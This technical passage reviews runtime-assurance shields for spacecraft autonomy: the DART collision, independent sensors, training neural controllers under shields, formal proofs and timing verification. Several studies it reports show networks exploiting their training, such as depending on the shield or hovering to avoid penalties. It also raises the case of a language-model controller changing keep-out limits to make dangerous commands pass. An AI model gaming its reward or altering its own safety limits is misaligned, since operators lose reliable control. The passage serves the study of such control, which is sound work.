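The shield also has to round commands in the safe direction. When separation is the only constraint, it can round braking up and thrust towards the target down. With several constraints, rounding to satisfy one may break another. If the thrusters on each of the three axes can only push forward, push backward or stay off for a whole step, there are only 27 possible commands, so the shield can run the one-step check on all of them and choose the acceptable command closest to the request.

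Some thrusters also need a pause between firings, like those in the earlier example that had to cool. *Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Impulsive Actuators and Dwell Time Constraints* (2023) models each firing as an instant change in velocity, with a minimum time before the next. The shield must then check the spacecraft's whole path up to the next possible firing.

### How DART hit its target

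None of these margins would have prevented the DART spacecraft from hitting its target in 2005. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to the navigation software, which continually compared its estimate of DART's position with sensor measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so each new estimate soon disagreed with the measurements too, and the software reset itself about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

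The velocity error was a known fault, but the team never installed the correction. Most of them didn't know that the software used this measurement. The simulator assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly, so tests before launch could not reveal the problem. Late in development, engineers also made the software rely more on its own estimates and less on measurements. Investigators later showed that the original setting would have ended the cycle of resets. The design was supposed to tolerate a velocity error of 2 m/s, but it failed with less than a third of that.

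DART also carried a laser-based sensor for close range. DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius and 200 m behind the target, before it could use the sensor to measure distance. It missed the sphere by less than 2 m. The sensor kept giving accurate directions but never supplied the distance, so DART steered straight at the target without knowing how far away it was.

The collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before the impact. DART hit the target at 1.5 m/s, and the inspector in the running example could stop from that speed in about 19 seconds. But the collision-avoidance function used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of impact, those data put DART 130 m from the target and moving away at 0.3 m/s.

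The inspector's shield would do no better with such an estimate. Its separation function would be about +4.7 m/s, so the shield would detect no danger of collision and would let the primary controller keep thrusting towards the target. The errors of 130 m and 1.8 m/s are 65 and 36 times the budget's allowances, and a margin large enough to cover them would rule out any close approach. A better override rule wouldn't help either, because it would use the same wrong estimate.

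### Independent sensors, consistency checks and retreat

NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors. The inspector could carry a small laser rangefinder connected only to the shield. The shield would then use the shorter of the two distances given by the rangefinder and the navigation software.

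A rangefinder can also give the closing speed if the shield compares readings over time. If each reading is accurate to 0.5 m, two readings 20 seconds apart give the average speed to within 0.05 m/s. This measurement is slow, but it would have been enough to expose DART's error. At its final speed, DART moved 30 m closer in 20 seconds, while its navigation data would have shown it moving 6 m farther away.

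Two sensors are not independent if their readings pass through the same software, or if the same glare from the Sun can blind both. An assessor should trace each measurement from the sensor to the shield.

Consistency checks need no extra hardware. Suppose the inspector's predicted position is accurate to 5 m and a new measurement is accurate to 2 m. If the two positions are more than 7 m apart, at least one of those limits must be wrong. DART made a similar comparison, but responded by resetting its navigation estimate using data from the faulty receiver. Software that counted the resets could have treated navigation as failed after the first few. Unusual fuel use is another warning sign. Operators noticed that DART was using too much fuel, but the spacecraft could not receive commands.

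A check can also miss a fault because the navigation software raises its uncertainty estimate to account for the mismatch. *Co-State Based Data Fusion and Risk Aware Filtering for Spacecraft Navigation* (2026) describes this problem and tests an additional check on data from a lunar lander's descent. The additional check detected an inconsistency well before the usual statistical alarms did.

When uncertainty grows, the spacecraft should retreat while its navigation estimate is still good enough to plan a safe departure. Suppose the inspector is hovering 20 m from the target when its relative navigation fails. It has 10 m of clearance, but the distance error may already take up 2 m of that. An unnoticed drift of 0.05 m/s could use up the other 8 m in 160 seconds. The shield has to start the retreat before then, along a path that stays clear of the target despite the same errors.

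False alarms waste fuel and time. If a retreat takes about 1.2 m/s, like the move to a parking ellipse in the running example, and the return takes the same, eight false alarms would use almost the whole 20 m/s allowance. DART's mission ended on a false alarm shortly after the collision, because its software had overestimated how much fuel it had used. About 30 per cent was still in the tank, but NASA concluded that it would have lasted only minutes longer, not long enough to complete the mission.

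Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row. If errors were independent from one second to the next, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about every six minutes, and requiring three consecutive warnings would reduce this to less than once a year. Real errors often persist, so false alarms under this rule would be more frequent. Waiting for two more warnings also adds two seconds to the delay. At 60 m and 0.32 m/s, with full braking and no navigation error, this raises the stopping distance from 1.4 m to 3.4 m.

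## Running a learned controller under the shield

The shield's guarantee holds whatever the primary controller commands, but the controller still determines whether the mission succeeds. If the controller is a neural network, its designers can train it without the shield and add the shield for flight, or train it with the shield running, possibly penalizing it for each intervention. This choice affects how often the shield intervenes in flight and how well the network performs when it does.

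### How networks come to depend on a shield

For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had the same mass and distance-dependent speed limit as the inspector in the running example. It started at rest 100 to 150 m from the target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The researchers used each training method on ten networks with different random seeds, then tested them with and without the shield.

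The table shows the docking results for one learning algorithm, with a switching shield that simulates its fallback.

| Task | Interventions penalised in training? | Docked with shield | Docked without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

A network depends on the shield if it does much worse without it, as many of the unpenalised networks did in two dimensions. This is partly because the training data paired the network's own command with the reward that followed, even when the shield had replaced the command. A network that commanded full thrust towards the target could therefore be rewarded for the shield's braking.

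The penalty reduced this dependence in two dimensions but didn't remove it, and the penalised networks also docked less often with the shield on. In three dimensions, the penalised networks did equally well with and without the shield. The unpenalised networks' three-dimensional result is hard to interpret. They averaged about −33 points with the shield on, which under the published scoring rules is possible only if the spacecraft spent much of its time above a speed limit that the shield was supposed to enforce.

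The study found that networks "sometimes" become dependent. Networks trained in the same way, but from different random seeds, could end up dependent or independent. But Hobbs and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that networks will become dependent unless the reward discourages it.

A network that depends on the shield is still safe if the shield always works. But it tends to fly at the edge of the safe set, where it constantly uses the margins meant for late commands and weak thrusters. It may also behave badly if an operator relaxes a rule that it relied on the shield to enforce.

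Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a shield and penalising broken rules. If training itself has to be safe, for example because it uses real hardware, they recommend using a shield and penalising its interventions. However, the penalty for an intervention was only 0.001 points, compared with at least 0.1 points per step for exceeding the speed limit. If the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps of a run, the network would lose only one point, which it would get back by docking. A larger penalty for interventions might have made training with a shield as consistent as training without one, but the researchers left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

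They also found that the best shield for training was a switching shield with a formula for its safe set. It intervenes only at the last moment, so the network can try more actions and learn from them than it can under an optimising shield, which corrects commands earlier.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from shielded training. Its networks control a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor, and choose how long to wait before the next control update. Without the shield and its penalty, the average wait was shorter on all three tasks, and control of the cart and the quadrotor was much worse. The experiment removed both together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

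### Satellites that schedule their own work

The same choice arises when a network decides when a satellite should take images, charge or slow its reaction wheels. In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained three networks without a shield in simulated three-orbit missions, then tested each one over 90 orbits, alone and under each of four shields. Reed and colleagues designed three of the shields, and the fourth was a set of handwritten rules about battery charge and wheel speed.

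| How the network was trained | Survived without a shield | Survived with a shield | Actions overridden by Reed and colleagues' shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 49.8% | 99.7–100% | About 6% |
| Stronger outside torques | 76.7% | 100% | Under 4% |
| No need to manage battery or wheels | 0% | 99.5–100% | About 37% |

The third network never learned to charge the battery, and without a shield the satellite lasted 2.4 orbits on average. With a shield, the satellite almost always survived, and the network collected more reward than the other two when there were only 1,000 or 2,000 imaging targets. When there were more, the other two did better because they charged at better times. The third charged only when the shield forced it to, which could happen while the satellite was passing over a cluster of targets.

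The handwritten rules intervened least, but a few satellites failed under them. These rules have not been proven safe, and they can miss situations their designers didn't think of.

Reed and colleagues found that the networks that worked best under a shield were trained with safety rules but without the shield. But Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2026) got better results by training with the shield. Their journal article *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking*, published in August, compared several ways of training and deploying shielded networks. Networks earned more reward and needed fewer interventions if the shield replaced unsafe actions during training and each intervention carried a penalty.

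This study and the one by Hamilton and colleagues both favour some kind of safety penalty, but they differ on whether the shield should run during training. A designer can try both in simulation. The comparison should include the intervention rate and the results with the shield off, because a network that depends on the shield can still have a high success rate with it on.

### Penalties that stop a spacecraft from docking

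A strong penalty for breaking constraints can teach a network to avoid its task. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that needs no shield in flight. Whenever the spacecraft breaks a constraint in training, the method reduces all the rewards it can earn afterwards. This works well for walking robots, but a docking spacecraft has to enter a corridor where the speed and pointing limits are easiest to break. The network learned to hover just outside the corridor, where it could collect nearly as much reward with no risk of a penalty. In simulations of a CubeSat, the spacecraft entered the corridor in 3.7 per cent of runs and never docked.

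Arora and colleagues call this "feasibility collapse". They calculate that if each step inside the corridor cuts future rewards by 30 per cent, the reward per step there must be about 43 times the reward for hovering outside, or the network will learn to hover. They solved the problem by adding a separate reward, not reduced by the safety penalty, for being in the docking position. The CubeSat then completed 79.4 per cent of its dockings, while its compliance with the constraints fell from 97.1 to 94.5 per cent.

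Some researchers train the controller to follow the safety rules itself, arguing that small satellites lack the computing power for a shield that solves an optimisation problem at every step. But a switching shield that uses a formula doesn't need a solver, and the trained controller's 94.5 per cent compliance is too low for a rule about collisions. This training can reduce how often the shield intervenes, but it doesn't replace the shield.

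### What a barrier filter adds to an inspection mission

In *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (November 2026), Pilone and Bucchioni tested an optimising shield on a simulated inspector. The inspector has to photograph the sunlit surface of a sphere of 50 m radius while staying at least 10 m from it. The shield uses the same square-root separation function as the running example. The inspector entered the keep-out zone in 33 per cent of episodes without the shield. With the shield, it never entered the zone in 2,000 episodes and still covered 99.2 per cent of the target on average.

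The 33 per cent figure may not be typical of a trained network. Pilone and Bucchioni don't say which controller produced it, but it is close to the 32.5 per cent they report for a planner that no longer had the spacecraft's correct position. Their neural network, which commanded the thrusters directly, failed in about 7 per cent of episodes. The result shows that the filter can contain a very poor controller without spoiling the inspection, though a good controller would leave it fewer violations to prevent.

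The planner lost track of the inspector's position because its map contained only 30 fixed viewpoints. When it let the inspector drift, the inspector ended up between viewpoints, but the planner continued as if the inspector were still at the last one. A learning controller with the same map received penalties for the resulting collisions. It couldn't distinguish safe drifts from dangerous ones, so it almost stopped letting the inspector drift and used 12.6 m/s of delta-v per episode. A planner that tracked the inspector's actual position used 3.4 m/s.

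Penalties for shield interventions could go wrong in the same way. If the shield checks how long the thrusters have been firing, but the network has no access to that timer, the network won't be able to predict some interventions. It may then learn to avoid useful manoeuvres altogether. The network's inputs should therefore include everything the shield uses to make its decision.

The shield also can't make up for a controller that wastes fuel. One of Pilone and Bucchioni's networks learned its own model of the mission and trained in it. That model did not penalize fuel use, and the network used 22 to 33 m/s per episode, more than the running example's entire allowance of 20 m/s.

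### A filter that is too cautious

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained a network to turn a spacecraft without pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone. They then added Breeden and Panagou's barrier filter and tested it with two values of $\mu$, which sets the filter's assumption about how strongly the spacecraft can brake its turn. Each column of the table covers 10,000 simulated turns.

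| | No filter | $\mu$ = 0.0025 | $\mu$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Average time to settle on the target | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |
| Never settled | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Average reward | 7,282 | 7,233 | 6,373 |

The filter removed every violation with either value. With the larger value, it delayed the average turn by less than a second. With the smaller value, the spacecraft took about a third longer to settle and was more than twice as likely to fail to settle as it was with no filter.

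By the stopping formula, dividing $\mu$ by 25 cuts the telescope's maximum allowed speed toward the cone to a fifth. The filter then interferes with many turns that would never have entered the cone.

The larger value is the highest that Breeden and Panagou's proof allows for this filter. A designer should normally start there and add separate margins for delay, disturbances and sensor errors, which engineers can test one at a time. Yang and Ben-Larbi's simulations had no disturbances, so a real spacecraft would need larger margins than theirs.

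### Slowing down along the network's own path

Even a well-tuned filter can cause problems by pushing the spacecraft into states that weren't in the network's training data. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied this with robot arms working near people. Their networks learned from recordings, made without a shield running, of people guiding the robot through a task. When a barrier filter pushed the arm sideways to avoid a person's hand, the arm often reached positions that weren't in the recordings, and the network couldn't recover.

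Römer and colleagues' alternative is path-consistent braking, in which the shield may change the arm's speed but not its path:

1. The network proposes a short sequence of positions.
2. A planner calculates the fastest smooth motion through them that the arm can perform.
3. The shield takes the next small part of that motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that stops the arm further along the same path.
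4. If the arm can't hit the person during either part, it carries out the first part, and the shield repeats the check. Otherwise, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The check accounts for every movement the person could make within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. On some tasks, it permits contact too gentle to cause injury.

The network receives camera images and joint positions but no direct measurement of speed. Its inputs are therefore much the same whether the arm is slowed or moving at full speed, and the network can continue the task when the person moves away.

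In three simulated tasks, the arm succeeded 69 per cent of the time with path-consistent braking, 70 per cent with the same joint control but no braking, and 4 per cent with a barrier filter. When a real robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area, it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with path-consistent braking and 43 per cent with the barrier filter. Without a shield, it succeeded in 77 per cent but broke the safety rule in every trial. With only 30 trials per method, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the two shields is large.

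This method would be harder to use for the inspector. The inspector's network needs velocity as an input, because two inspectors in the same place will drift differently if their velocities differ. A slowed inspector could therefore still be in a state that was absent from the training data. The target also stays where it is, whereas a person's hand usually moves out of the way. An inspector that stopped on a path leading into the keep-out zone would have to wait there, using fuel, until a planner found another route. Römer and colleagues designed their method for moving obstacles and leave replanning around fixed ones to future work.

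Path-consistent braking could suit a spacecraft's robotic arm, or an inspector waiting for another to pass. For the approach itself, it may be more practical to train the network with shield interventions so that it learns what to do after them.

### A hand-tuned shield and a certified one

In *AERO-VPA*, Lee (2026) tested a shield on a simulated drone flying through forests. The shield stores obstacles that the camera detected in the last 15 seconds and limits how fast the drone may approach them. If the drone gets too close to one, the shield backs it up along the path it has just flown, then nudges it towards its next waypoint. Across 180 missions, the shield raised one network's success rate from 21.1 to 52.2 per cent and cut its crash rate from 72.2 to 22.2 per cent, but the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8 to 23.3 per cent.

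Lee examined the crashes in a pilot set of 36 missions. With the first version of the shield there were 11 crashes, and the shield was flying the drone in 10 of them. Most of the collisions were with trees beside or behind the camera. With Lee's revised version there were nine crashes, and the shield was flying in seven of them. Most of these collisions were with trees in the camera's view.

The shield may not have caused these crashes, because it takes over when the drone is already in danger, and the same network crashed 27 times without it. But a certified shield should never let the drone reach a state from which its fallback fails, and Lee's shield often did.

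Lee proves that the speed limit works for a single remembered obstacle if the drone follows its commands exactly. The shield that flew doesn't meet those conditions, and Lee states that it carries no safety guarantee:

- The drone responds after a delay of about a quarter of a second, and then only gradually.
- The shield corrects for several obstacles one after another, so a later correction can undo an earlier one.
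- It can't account for obstacles that the camera never saw or that the shield has forgotten.
- It assumes that obstacles don't move.

The formula resembles the inspector's separation function, so an assessor can't tell from it alone whether a shield is certified. The assessor needs a proof that covers the delay, all the constraints together and the fallback. A hand-tuned shield may still be worth having, as Lee's results show, but the evidence for it is a measured crash rate, which could change with a different forest or network.

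The study also shows how a network can get stuck after an override. Lee's networks had learned largely to repeat their previous command. An early one matched the expert's recorded commands to within about 0.02 m/s but failed all 60 of its test missions. If the shield stopped the drone, such a network might keep commanding it to stay still. The nudge after each intervention is meant to get the drone moving again.

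### Where AI planners fit

AI can also adjust the controller's settings, or design the controller before launch. Sportelli, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, built an adaptive layer that changes the priorities of a conventional predictive controller, such as how closely to follow the target and how heavily to penalise coming near a hostile spacecraft. The predictive controller plans the thrust, and the adaptive layer never commands it. The system won a competition held in a spaceflight simulator.

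This system's keep-out limits are soft constraints and its barrier filter is optional, so the conventional control underneath doesn't make it a certified shield. The adaptive layer can also change the controller's target separation distance. A shield under this system would need its own fixed keep-out limit that the adaptive layer could not change.

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) use a language model only on the ground, to tune the training of the network that flies the spacecraft. The language model reads the results of earlier experiments, changes the settings in a training program and runs it again. On a docking problem with a keep-out zone, the network stayed outside the zone for every random seed they tested, while a random search over the same settings found no acceptable network.

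They check each improvement by retraining with new seeds and undoing the language model's changes one at a time, which guards against mistaking luck for progress. These checks don't prove that the network is safe from every starting state, so it would still need a shield.

Jain and Linares also cite work in which language models operate a simulated spacecraft directly. A shield can treat such a model as its primary controller. The model may take several seconds to reply, so the shield must keep checking the previous command until the reply arrives. Any attempt by the model to redraw keep-out zones or switch off rules should go through the same checks as a human operator's. Otherwise the model could make a dangerous command acceptable by changing the limits.

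## Verifying the trusted core

The induction proof for the override rule assumes, among other things, that the prediction is accurate and that the processor finishes on time. Verifying the trusted core means finding evidence for each assumption.

| What engineers must show | Method | Evidence | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model covers the real motion | Compare predictions with flight data and detailed simulations | The largest prediction error | Conditions in flight resemble those they tested |
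| The safe set lies inside the constraints | Algebra, or a solver that searches for a counterexample | A proof that no state in the set breaks a constraint | The constraints cover the real hazards |
| The fallback keeps the spacecraft in the safe set | A theorem prover or reachability analysis | A proof that the set is invariant | Thrust, mass and disturbances stay within stated limits |
| The override rule preserves the safe set | Induction | A proof that holds for any primary controller | State estimates stay within their margins |
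| The code implements the rule | Code review, testing, or a proof about the code itself | A link from each formula to the code, with test results | The compiler and software libraries are correct |
| The code finishes on time | Timing analysis of every path through the program | An upper limit on computing time | The analysis describes the processor correctly |
| Nothing bypasses the shield | Trace every route to the thrusters and inject faults | Wiring diagrams, memory permissions and fault-test results | No route is missing from the list |

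A gap in any row can undo the guarantee. For example, even a perfect proof of the override rule gives little protection if the thruster electronics also accept commands from another source. The safe set, the fallback and the override rule are mathematical, so a computer can check proofs about them line by line. The rest depends on the physical spacecraft and processor, which engineers have to measure, analyse or test.

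### A braking proof that a computer can check

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof about a train that must not pass a point $e$ on the track. The train is at position $x$ and moving at speed $v$. In each control cycle, the driver, possibly a neural network, either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. The next cycle begins at most $T$ seconds later.

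The proof needs a condition that is true at the start and stays true:

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e.$$

In words, the train can still stop before $e$. The driver may always brake, but may accelerate only if the train could do so for the full $T$ seconds and then still stop in time:

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

This second inequality is the *guard condition*. The proof then takes four steps:

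1. The first condition holds at the start, by assumption.
2. It implies safety. The stopping distance $v^2/2B$ is never negative, so $x$ cannot exceed $e$.
3. Braking preserves it. After $t$ seconds, the train has moved forward by $vt - Bt^2/2$ and its speed is $v - Bt$. With these values in the condition, every term containing $t$ cancels and $x + v^2/2B$ is unchanged.
4. Accelerating preserves it too. The position plus the stopping distance grows with time, so the worst case is at $T$ seconds, and the guard condition has already covered that case.

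Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and has one-second cycles. It needs 200 m to stop, but it may accelerate only if it has about 230 m of clear track. With 215 m left it is still safe, but the guard condition allows only braking.

A person has to supply the invariant condition. A proof assistant such as KeYmaera X then checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and the equations of motion. The shield is derived directly from the proof. It tests the guard condition whenever the network commands acceleration, and brakes if the test fails.

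For the inspector, the guard condition gives the stopping distance with delay calculated in the section on margins, which was 1.4 m at 60 m from the target. The train proof uses a model in which braking never makes the speed negative, but thrusters can push a spacecraft backwards, and an inspector that has stopped may start to drift. A proof for the inspector must therefore include the orbital terms in the equations of motion and also cover what happens after the stop.

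The train's shield can also learn how well the brakes work. In a second version of the model, the actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the command and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield starts with cautious limits on both constants and tightens them as it measures the train's acceleration. Feng and colleagues require that new information can only enlarge the set of permitted states, so that learning never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

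Measuring the thrusters' force in flight could recover some of the inspector's margin. The margin budget allowed for thrusters that deliver only half their force, which raised the stopping distance from 1.4 to 2.5 m. If the measurements showed that they delivered at least 90 per cent, the distance would fall to about 1.5 m. The guarantee would then be statistical, because the measurements contain noise. It would fail if a thruster weakened after the shield had measured it, since the model treats $\theta$ as constant.

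### One proof for many shields

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have proved a general version of the override rule that designers can adapt to their own vehicles. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, wrote it for PVS, a theorem prover. A designer chooses a condition for the shield to monitor and a handover condition, which describes the states from which the fallback works, and then has to prove three things:

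1. At the start, the vehicle is safe and satisfies at least one of the two conditions.
2. Whatever the primary controller does between two checks, the vehicle stays safe. If it no longer satisfies the monitored condition at the next check, it satisfies the handover condition.
3. From any state that satisfies the handover condition, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe.

The framework supplies the rest of the proof. The primary controller can remain a black box as long as the designer can bound what it might do. In the worked example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a boundary near a wall. The proof assumes only that the primary controller's acceleration is positive and no stronger than the brakes.

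While writing the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that they also needed to specify how often the shield must check. If a vehicle starts from rest at a distance $L$ from the boundary, and speeds up and slows down at the same rate $A$, it has to start braking by the halfway point. It can reach that point in $\sqrt{L/A}$ seconds, so the time between checks cannot be longer than that. With 50 m of clearance and the inspector's acceleration of 0.083 m/s², the limit is about 24 seconds. An inspector that was already moving would need more frequent checks.

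The same team applied the framework to drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close, and the proof again produced a limit on the time between checks. This version also covers shields that return control to the primary controller, for which it adds a fourth proof that the monitored condition holds again by the time the fallback returns control. An inspector with an unlatched shield would need this proof, since control may switch back and forth many times during one approach. The paper also cites earlier proofs for aircraft collision avoidance, ground robots and trains, all in the logic that KeYmaera X uses.

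### A missing mass

A small slip in a formula can make a failed test look like a pass. In their 2021 docking paper, Dunlap and colleagues need to show that the thrusters are strong enough for the spacecraft to obey its speed limit everywhere within 10 km of the target. With its terms regrouped, their printed test is

$$u_{\max} \ge 3n^2R_{\max} + (2n + \nu_1)\,v_{\text{limit}},$$

where $v_{\text{limit}} = \nu_0 + \nu_1 R_{\max}$ is the speed limit at the greatest distance, 10 km. The left side of the test is a force and the right side is an acceleration. With the paper's values, including a speed limit that rises by $4n$ for each metre of distance, the right side is about 0.29 m/s². The maximum thrust is 1 N, and 1 is more than 0.29, so the spacecraft appears to pass. But 1 N gives a 12 kg spacecraft an acceleration of only 0.083 m/s². To pass the test with the mass included, it would need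 about 3.4 N. The next test in the same paper does divide the force by the mass.

The simulated spacecraft may well have been safe, but the printed argument doesn't establish it. The printed test assumes a speed of 41 m/s at 10 km, although another rule limits the spacecraft to 10 m/s along each axis. If it flies straight in at 10 m/s, its speed limit falls by 0.041 m/s every second, and the thrusters can slow it about twice as fast. Dunlap and colleagues' 2023 version of the test divides by the mass and accounts for the 10 m/s limits. With the 2021 values, it still requires a deceleration of 0.105 m/s², which is more than the thrusters can provide, so a designer would need a less pessimistic test to complete the proof.

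A theorem prover would probably have caught this error, because the equations of motion contain $F/m$ and the proof would have failed where the mass was missing. But provers usually treat quantities as plain numbers and don't check units automatically.

The NASA braking paper's printed formula for the switching position also has inconsistent units, because it subtracts a time from a speed. For a vehicle that accelerates at 4 m/s², has 1 m of room and checks every half second, the formula would put the switching point at 1.125 m, beyond the boundary. The prover checks a computer file, which may not match the printed paper. An assessor should therefore compare the flight code with the file that the prover accepted, and check the units in every formula by hand.

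### From formula to code

An optimising shield needs the derivative of each control barrier function, and engineers can make mistakes when they work these out by hand. In the earlier braking example, an inspector 20 m from the target and closing at 1 m/s had to brake with 0.44 N. Part of that force is needed because the permitted speed falls as the inspector gets closer. If a programmer left this term out of the derivative, the shield would allow about 0.3 N of thrust *towards* the target. The barrier function would still be correct, so a test that only compared its values with those in the paper would miss the error.

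*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) removes this source of error. The designer writes the constraints, the equations of motion and, if necessary, a fallback. JAX, a Python library, then calculates the derivatives. This is especially useful for shields that simulate their fallback, because they need derivatives along the whole simulated path.

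Automatic differentiation in JAX is exact apart from rounding, but it adds JAX and its compiler to the trusted core. It also can't detect a wrong formula, so if a designer leaves the mass out of a constraint, JAX will differentiate the incorrect constraint.

Flight software may not be the program that researchers tested. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a shield written in Python on three commercial boards and in C++, which is more common in spacecraft, on a radiation-tolerant board. The C++ version also used different solvers, so evidence about the Python version doesn't automatically apply to it. Engineers can run both versions on the same large set of states and commands and investigate every difference, but agreement on those cases is weaker than a proof that both programs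 implement the same rule.

### A measured maximum is not a proven one

The timing results look good for the shield that uses formulas. On the radiation-tolerant board, Dunlap and colleagues ran a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 nodes, followed by the shield. The network and shield together took about 0.15 milliseconds on average and never more than 2 milliseconds. The table gives times for the shield alone, across states known to be safe and states that might have been unsafe.

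| Type of optimising shield | Typical time, radiation-tolerant board | Longest time, same board | Longest time, commercial boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the safe set | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms | 148 ms |
| Simulated fallback | 0.5–5.6 ms | 9.2 ms | 543 ms |
| Step-by-step constraints with a nonlinear solver | 4–15 ms | 60 s | 579 ms |

The researchers stopped the solver at 60 seconds, so the true time could have been longer. The 543 ms figure may be a labelling mistake, because the measurements it comes from closely resemble the nonlinear solver's results on the same board. Without it, the longest time for a simulated fallback on a commercial board was 64 ms.

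The paper concludes that every type of shield except the one with the nonlinear solver can run ten times per second, but this is true only for states known to be safe. In other states, even the formula-based shield once took 148 ms on a commercial board, which is longer than the 100 ms available per update. A shield especially needs to be on time in those states, because a disturbance or a sensor fault may have put the spacecraft there.

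A longer test might also find a longer time. The 2 ms maximum was more than 13 times the average in that test of 10,000 cases. Even if the tests represent flight perfectly and no run in 10,000 exceeds a limit, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a shield that runs ten times per second, or 864,000 times a day, would exceed the limit about 260 times a day. To prove a maximum running time, engineers have to analyse the longest path through the program and the slowest behaviour of the processor, including delays when other programs use the same memory. Dunlap and colleagues say that this worst case is often unknown or difficult to derive, so they report the longest time they observed.

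An iteration limit makes the analysis easier because the solver can no longer run indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues report that optimisation-based control for flying near another spacecraft stays close to optimal with only five or six iterations. A command that is close to optimal may still break a constraint, so the shield should check the solver's command at the limit and use the fallback if that command fails. The fallback's command has to be ready before the deadline, so the shield should calculate it first and run the solver in the remaining time.

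The network's first run after start-up needs to be timed separately. On the radiation-tolerant board, it took up to 0.79 ms, about 30 times as long as usual, because the software compiles the network the first time it runs. This delay would matter more on a slower processor that had just restarted close to the target.

### Radiation and separate hardware

Radiation can corrupt a spacecraft's memory or make its processor malfunction. Commercial processors have no special protection and mostly fly on shorter missions in low orbits. Radiation-tolerant ones can survive longer missions there, and radiation-hardened ones can survive long missions in higher orbits too. Dunlap and colleagues left tests on hardened processors to future work. Hardened processors are usually slower, so the times above don't apply to them.

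In the standard format for storing decimal numbers, flipping a single bit can turn a keep-out radius of 10 m into 2.5 m. The program would run normally and finish on time, and every check would pass against the wrong limit. A watchdog timer, which restarts a processor that stops responding, would not detect this fault because the processor is still responding. Error-correcting memory helps, and the shield can also keep several copies of each setting and compare them before every check.

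If the shield and the primary controller share a processor, a single crash can stop both. The operating system can keep their memory apart and reserve time for the shield, but then the operating system becomes part of the trusted core. A separate processor gives stronger protection, provided it has its own power supply and the thruster valves can't open unless it enables them. It also needs its own route to the sensors. DART's collision-avoidance function failed to prevent a collision because it relied on the same wrong position estimate as the main guidance system.

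A second processor may be hard to fit on a 12 kg spacecraft. The radiation-tolerant board in the timing tests can draw almost 40 W, while the satellite in the earlier battery example used 15 W in total. A switching shield that uses a formula needs only basic arithmetic, so a much smaller chip could run it. A designer could run an optimising shield on the main computer for smooth control and leave the final decision to a simple switching shield on the small chip.

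The designer also has to decide what the valves do if the shield's processor fails. If they close, the inspector coasts, which is safe only if it was on a passively safe trajectory at that moment. If they take commands directly from the primary controller, the spacecraft no longer has a shield. Running a second copy of the fallback on another processor avoids both outcomes, but the switch between the copies must also be verified.

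Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which an operator can send scripted commands that override the autonomous controller. An assessor should check whether those commands still go through the shield. Operators may need a way to bypass the shield if it is faulty, but the bypass should require separate authorisation, and the log should record every use.

### How much assurance each part needs

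Aviation regulators require more rigorous development for software whose failure could cause more harm. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues studied for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration whether a shield could reduce this burden (*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, 2020). Their example is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. They assign a high assurance level to the monitor, the switch and a simpler control mode, and a low one to the complex automatic landing software.

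The report concludes that this arrangement makes certification easier and gives equivalent safety. The easier certification depends on the monitor and switch being easier to verify than the automatic landing software, which the report describes as a design intention. The report also calls monitoring the safety boundary the key element, so a designer who gets that boundary wrong loses the benefit.

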